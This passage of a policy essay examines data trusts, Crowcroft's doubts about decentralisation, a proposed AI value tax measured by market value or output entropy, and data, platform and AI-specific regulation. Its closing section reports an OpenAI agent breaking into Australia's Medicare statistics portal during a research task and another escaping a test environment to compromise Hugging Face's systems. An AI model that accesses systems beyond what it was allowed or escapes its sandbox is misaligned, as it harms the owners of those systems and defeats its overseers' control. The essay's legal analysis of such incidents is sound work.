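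The Data Trusts Initiative, which Lawrence's group ran with Delacroix, came closest to testing the 2019 proposal. Gardner (2022) reported that in March 2022 it announced pilots in Brixham, a Devon fishing town, and within the Born in Scotland study of pregnancy and childhood. It also funded a pilot on GP records, after more than a million people had opted out of an NHS data-sharing scheme.

The health pilots produced studies of how a trust could work. In the GP project, researchers held two focus groups with patients, who generally supported a legal trust and wanted patients among the trustees, according to the Patient Information Forum. The resulting article, *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, makes a "conceptual argument" for setting up the trust as a charity. In July 2023, researchers on the Scottish project were still studying how the model "might work" in health research (University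 of Warwick's *Research Outputs*). This work is useful evidence of what patients want, but it doesn't show that trustees can get better terms from a powerful company, which is the main reason to have them.

### Crowcroft's cautions about decentralisation

In recent slides, Crowcroft argues for spreading data and services across many systems, but also lists reasons for doubt. *Governance of (and by) FL* (2025) is a talk on federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. In it, he argues that decentralised systems "might be less vulnerable" to ransomware, citing recent attacks on centralised systems at companies including the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover.

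The same talk describes coordination without a central agency as both easier and harder. In January 2026, Crowcroft said only that it "is hard". He gave no example, but the insurer's program would have this problem. If the insurer changed its formula, thousands of Databoxes would need the new version, including some that were offline or that their owners had tampered with, and someone would have to decide which version was correct.

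Crowcroft also warns against expecting technology to supply trust, which in decentralised systems is "a social construct". Of systems where friends store backups of each other's data, he asks, "How do we know they really are our friends?" Encryption can show that a message came from the holder of a key, but not that the holder is honest. He points instead to the political economist Elinor Ostrom's eight rules for communities that manage a shared resource, which include monitoring, cheap ways to settle disputes and penalties that start small. A decentralised system would therefore still need some form of enforcement.

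His last concern is that decentralised systems tend to recentralise. Among the examples in *Redhouse Gases*, email began decentralised but webmail is now centralised, and a fairly small, clustered group of miners now runs Bitcoin. Crowcroft and colleagues partly blame network effects, because people join the service that others already use. Even someone who builds an independent system may depend on central services to connect it to everyone else.

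HAT shows some of the same pressure. Its first installation, in 2016, ran on Amazon's cloud, although Ng notes that people could also run an account on a home computer. Dataswyft now hosts its customers' accounts in its own "Vaults". If most users stay there, two of Crowcroft's four safeguards become much weaker, because users would have few other providers to switch to and the exchange would be unlikely to evict the company that built it.

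## Crowcroft's doubts about regulating AI, and the proposed alternatives

A personal data store can protect only the data its owner still controls. Much of the data AI companies use to train their models is already public, and for that data Crowcroft and Nakib suggest a tax instead. The tax is the most concrete of three proposals in *Towards International Governance of AI?*, which is undated but was online by April 2024. Before proposing it, they argue that the usual ways of governing technology don't suit AI.

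### What there is to govern

Crowcroft and Nakib begin by asking what "AI governance" is supposed to govern. They treat the phrase as the latest fashion, after "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and wonder whether people mean a kind of software or intelligence itself. They also suspect the real subject is "who will own the new means of production".

They then list technologies that countries have tried to manage together: nuclear weapons, radio spectrum, Earth orbits, shipping and air traffic, recombinant DNA, and attempts to alter the weather. They find that these cases differ from AI in two ways. First, none involves governing intelligence, although recombinant DNA comes closest because it could be used to create or destroy intelligence. Second, none is a technology that everyone might one day use.

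Radio spectrum is a poor fit for the second claim. Billions of people use it daily through their phones, and regulators manage it by licensing networks and approving devices, without supervising each caller. The first claim has a similar weakness. At the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, scientists agreed on how to contain risky experiments without needing to govern or define life.

The comparisons do need testing, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that people who propose such models for AI have "seldom interrogated the relevance of these models in any detail". Crowcroft and Nakib do consider whether the models are relevant, but only for AI as a whole. The policy paper *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* instead divides the subject into nine policy areas across data, computing power and models. It considers what would give states a reason to cooperate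 on each, such as harm that crosses borders or companies that move to wherever the rules are weakest. Someone could accept that nobody can govern "intelligence" and still want a treaty on one of those areas.

Crowcroft and Nakib expect the "orthodoxy" to produce more summits and reports, along with risk measurement, agreed standards and a new institute modelled on the UN's climate panel. They dismiss these as "variants of rules that apply to fungible material goods" and think humanity has only one chance to get the choice right. But a single chance is also a reason to prefer methods with a track record. Standards work well enough in air traffic, one of their own examples, and Crowcroft and Nakib do not explain why standards for AI would fail.

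### A tax on the value of AI

The tax is based on the premise that a model's value comes mainly from its training data. Crowcroft and Nakib call public data the "oxygen" of AI and cite the example of Common Crawl, a free archive of much of the public web. They compare AI companies to the landowners who enclosed common land and then charged farmers to graze their cattle on it.

The analogy is imperfect because, as Crowcroft himself said in arguing that data isn't property, copying a web page leaves the original where it was. The premise is also too strong, because even if public data is essential to a model, so are the computers, the engineers and the money to pay for them. Anyone can download Common Crawl, but few organisations have built a valuable model from it. In *Ten Years of Turing*, Crowcroft recalls that Edinburgh lost the chance to build the first large language model a decade ago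 because of the "cost of storage" for a few terabytes of that archive.

There would still be a case for a tax if public data contributed only some of the value, because the public would then have a claim to some of the return. Crowcroft and Nakib take their model from the economist Thomas Piketty, who proposed an annual tax on wealth to stop it concentrating in fewer hands. Such a tax is based on what an asset is worth, whether or not it makes a profit that year. They prefer a tax to nationalising AI because they think most people doubt that states manage things well. In *Redhouse Gases*, Crowcroft and his co-authors had declined to follow Piketty, and the later essay does not explain the change.

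They say that the rate need not be high but do not name one. Suppose it were 2%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026 worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The tax would be:

0.02 × $1.75 trillion = $35 billion a year

That comes to a little over $4 for each person on earth. The bill would also depend heavily on the valuation date. At the share prices Fortune reported, it would have fallen below $30 billion within a week and risen to about $43 billion by 4 December. A company's market value also reflects its staff, brand and expected future products as well as its existing models, so a tax on "the AI" alone would raise less.

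Crowcroft and Nakib leave open who would benefit. They mention four possibilities:

- A government could collect the money and spend it on public goods.
- The people whose data the company used could receive it directly, although they would be hard to identify.
- The company could pay in kind by letting people use its model for free.
- The company could pay for a public version of its product and keep it running.

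The choice matters most across borders. If the US government collected Anthropic's $35 billion, a blogger in Kenya whose posts helped train Claude might get nothing. Free access would reach more countries, but many AI companies already offer a free version to attract customers, so they might give up little.

The two also expect the tax to discourage companies from taking data without consent, but it is hard to see how, since a company would owe the same 2% whether it had paid for its data or copied it without asking. To discourage this, the tax would have to be lower for data obtained with permission, and officials would then need records of training data, which companies often keep secret.

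Collecting a tax is a further problem, especially given Crowcroft's own doubts about state power. In *Emerging Technologies and Emerging Challenges*, a talk to an international relations audience, Crowcroft (2025) claimed that hardly anyone can force the largest companies to comply, and cited the FBI's dispute with Apple, which resisted an order to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The slides also put Apple's market value far above the UK's GDP. That was wrong at the time, since Apple was worth roughly $3.3 trillion and the UK produced about $3.6 trillion a year, and the comparison also confuses a company's total value with a country's output in a single year. Still, if governments are too weak to regulate these firms, they may also be too weak to tax them. A tax is at least easier to check than a rule about how to build models, because officials can tell whether a company has paid without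 understanding its software.

### Measuring value by entropy

Unlike Anthropic, a model inside a larger company such as Google has no share price. Crowcroft and Nakib say a "naive" method would be to look at the data a model was trained on. Because companies may not disclose all of that data, Crowcroft and Nakib would rather compute "the entropy of the output".

Entropy, in information theory, measures how unpredictable a message is:

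H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

Here p is the probability of each possible symbol, and the sum over all of them gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a toss of a two-headed coin has zero because the result is certain.

If a machine writes text by picking each character at random from 26 letters and a space, the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 4.75 bits a character. English has only about one bit a character once the calculation allows for the preceding text, because a reader can often guess what comes next. After "elephan", for example, the letter "t" carries almost no information. A tax on entropy would therefore be nearly five times as high on a thousand characters of gibberish (about 4,750 bits) as on a thousand characters of good English (about 1,000 bits).

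The measure also works poorly for factual questions. A good model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France scores zero bits of entropy, while a bad model that picks at random from 16 capitals scores four.

Crowcroft and Nakib may have a better measure in mind, because they add that a good model should produce short outputs that are "highly instructive", and that the tax should depend on how instructive they are over time. This avoids the problem of gibberish, which teaches nobody anything. But the formula can't measure how instructive an output is, because it ignores whether a statement is true and what the reader already knew. A student may learn from a proof that a professor already knows. Officials could test how much a model improves people's performance on particular tasks, but they would have to choose the people and the tasks, then put a price on the improvement.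 For a listed company, market value would be a simpler basis for the tax, although it fluctuates.

### AI Village and AI Home

The second proposal, AI Village, treats AIs as possible moral beings. They would have a virtual country in cyberspace, govern themselves and perhaps write a constitution. Some would visit the human world on visas, including work visas, and might need a sponsor. Crowcroft and Nakib compare the visitors to a species introduced into an ecosystem under controls. They do not say who would run the computers hosting the country. Whoever did could switch it off, so the country's independence would depend on them.

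AI Home would give each person an assistant that knows everything about them and works only for them. Its owner would set its values and take full responsibility for it, so cultures could differ without a global code. Some of this is already technically plausible. In *Small data*, a set of undated slides, Crowcroft and the journalist Wendy Grossman suggest small language models that run on a device in someone's pocket and might share the work of answering queries without sharing the data. An assistant like this would need the protection of a personal data store, since anyone who controlled it would learn everything about its owner.

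### Comments on the EU AI Act and UK policy

Crowcroft has doubts about governing AI, but he seems to have published little or nothing about the EU AI Act itself. The governance essay, *Ten Years of Turing* and the January 2026 slides on re-decentralisation don't mention it. When Crowcroft and Grossman listed the threats facing large language models, they named regulators for data protection, privacy, antitrust and competition, but none for AI. In 2023 Crowcroft joined a panel on AI regulation at Queen Mary University of London, but the Cloud Legal Project, which organised it, records only that he and the computer scientist Jat Singh commented on the field and its "techno-legal requirements". His paper with Singh, Ian Walden and Jean Bacon on responsibility and machine learning dates from 2016, five years before the European Commission proposed the act.

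In an August 2023 blog post, *AI4IP*, Crowcroft (2023) asked in passing whether the hype around generative AI was a "regulatory capture plan". He also noted that Common Crawl may contain private data that the GDPR covers, and that the largest models are too big for the usual tools that explain a model's output, which puts liability and responsibility "at risk". In another post that month, he suggested using ChatGPT to test whether supposedly anonymous data really is anonymous.

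Crowcroft briefly criticised UK policy in slides from December 2025. He wanted the Alan Turing Institute to "speak truth to power", for example by saying that the growth of data centres in the UK is "environmentally unacceptable" and that autonomous weapons are "unethical". He added that the government needs better advice, apparently because it still believes that large language models require an upgrade to the electricity grid. The slides give no figures or reasoning. Crowcroft had made a similar complaint about data centres in June 2024, when he said in *Campaign for Re-Decentralization* (Crowcroft, 2024) that AI had helped to make the cloud "unsustainable, almost as bad as bitcoin".

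Better control of personal data would not solve either problem. A drone can choose a target without identifying anyone, and a data centre uses the same electricity whether or not the data it processes is personal. The EU AI Act would also do little about them, since it exempts military systems and leaves the siting of data centres to planning law.

### Regulating data and platforms, or regulating AI

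McDougall (2023), in *More Speed, Less Haste*, makes a fuller case for relying on existing kinds of law. He argues that a separate law for AI is a mistake because AI is so hard to define. He also worries that the UK's hands-off approach could end in hasty legislation after a moral panic. He would instead extend data protection law, and the ICO's powers, to the risks of all automated decision-making. The same rules would then cover a lender's scoring model and a points table written by its staff, which makes sense because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm either way.

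The proposal would give more work to a regulator that is already slow to answer complaints. It would also stretch data protection law well beyond personal data, because McDougall wants to cover risks to organisations and society as well as individuals. The law would then differ from an AI law partly in name, although he would keep one regulator and avoid the problem of defining AI.

The lawyer Chris Marsden starts from the power of platforms. He and Ian Brown had earlier argued for interoperability, which means that rival services can connect to one another, as phone networks do. In *Interoperability*, Marsden and Rob Nicholls (2019) point out that publishing an algorithm does little for its users because the code and the data keep changing. They would make dominant platforms open their software interfaces to rivals and regulators. A regulator could then feed test posts into a social network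 and watch in real time how the system ranked them. Users could also move to a rival and still keep in touch with their friends, which would weaken the network effects that Crowcroft blames for centralisation.

Marsden and Nicholls admit that badly designed connections could expose personal data to more companies. Their main precedent was also slow, since the EU's case against Microsoft began in 1993 and the remedies came in 2004. The duty to connect would apply only to dominant platforms, so a small firm with a dangerous model would escape it. Perhaps for that reason, they want basic ethical standards as well as interoperability. These standards would apply to all AI that the public encounters and include an assessment of its effect on privacy and human rights.

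The best argument for AI-specific rules is that some serious harms involve neither personal data nor a dominant platform. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of AI tools for biological design. Someone might use one to make a virus more dangerous, working only from published protein data. The GDPR would not apply to the model, and opening its interface to rivals could increase the danger. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development and defences against the misuse of biological tools. Such a regulator could require tests before anyone used the model, the sort of proactive protection that Crowcroft finds missing from data protection law.

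The EU's experience confirms that such rules are difficult to write. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025) considers the act broadly proportionate, partly because companies have some choice in how they comply. But lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models late, under the influence of ChatGPT, and based it on assumptions about the industry that soon looked doubtful. They assumed that a model's developer could vouch for it, but many developers now train models on the output of other models and may not know enough to do so. It was also unclear which firms counted as "providing" a model.

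This supports the view that rules for a particular technology become outdated quickly, but it doesn't show that data law would do better. Meyers also fears that national authorities will interpret the AI Act differently from one another, and the evidence for that fear is what happened with the GDPR.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task at the time (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026), and it reached public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI angered the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, by taking months to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says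 it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, 2026). Officials' emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures to control rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

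Data protection law would apply if the files identified patients, but not if they held only totals, such as the number of claims in each state, however serious the intrusion. Under the GDPR, for example, the portal's operator would have to report a breach of patient data within 72 hours of learning about it. That deadline is of little use if the company behind the intrusion is slow to tell the operator.

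Computer crime law protects restricted files whether or not they contain personal data. It is hard to apply here because the usual offence requires a person to seek access that they know is unauthorised, and staff who asked an agent for health research may not have intended that. The problem also arises in other cases. After OpenAI reported in July that an agent had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* considered how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply.

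AI-specific law fits the breach better, but not perfectly. The EU AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks from the most powerful models could cover the risk that an agent breaks into other people's systems, and it does not depend on personal data or on anyone's intent. The duty to report "serious incidents" might still not have applied to a similar breach in Europe, because the act defines these incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that opened some statistical files might have caused none of these.

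The rule of responsibility in AI Home would deal with intent more simply, by making whoever keeps an AI answer for everything it does. OpenAI would then be liable for its agent's intrusion regardless of what its staff had wanted. But Crowcroft and Nakib suggest the rule for personal assistants, where it could make a family pay for a break-in caused by a fault that only the manufacturer could find.
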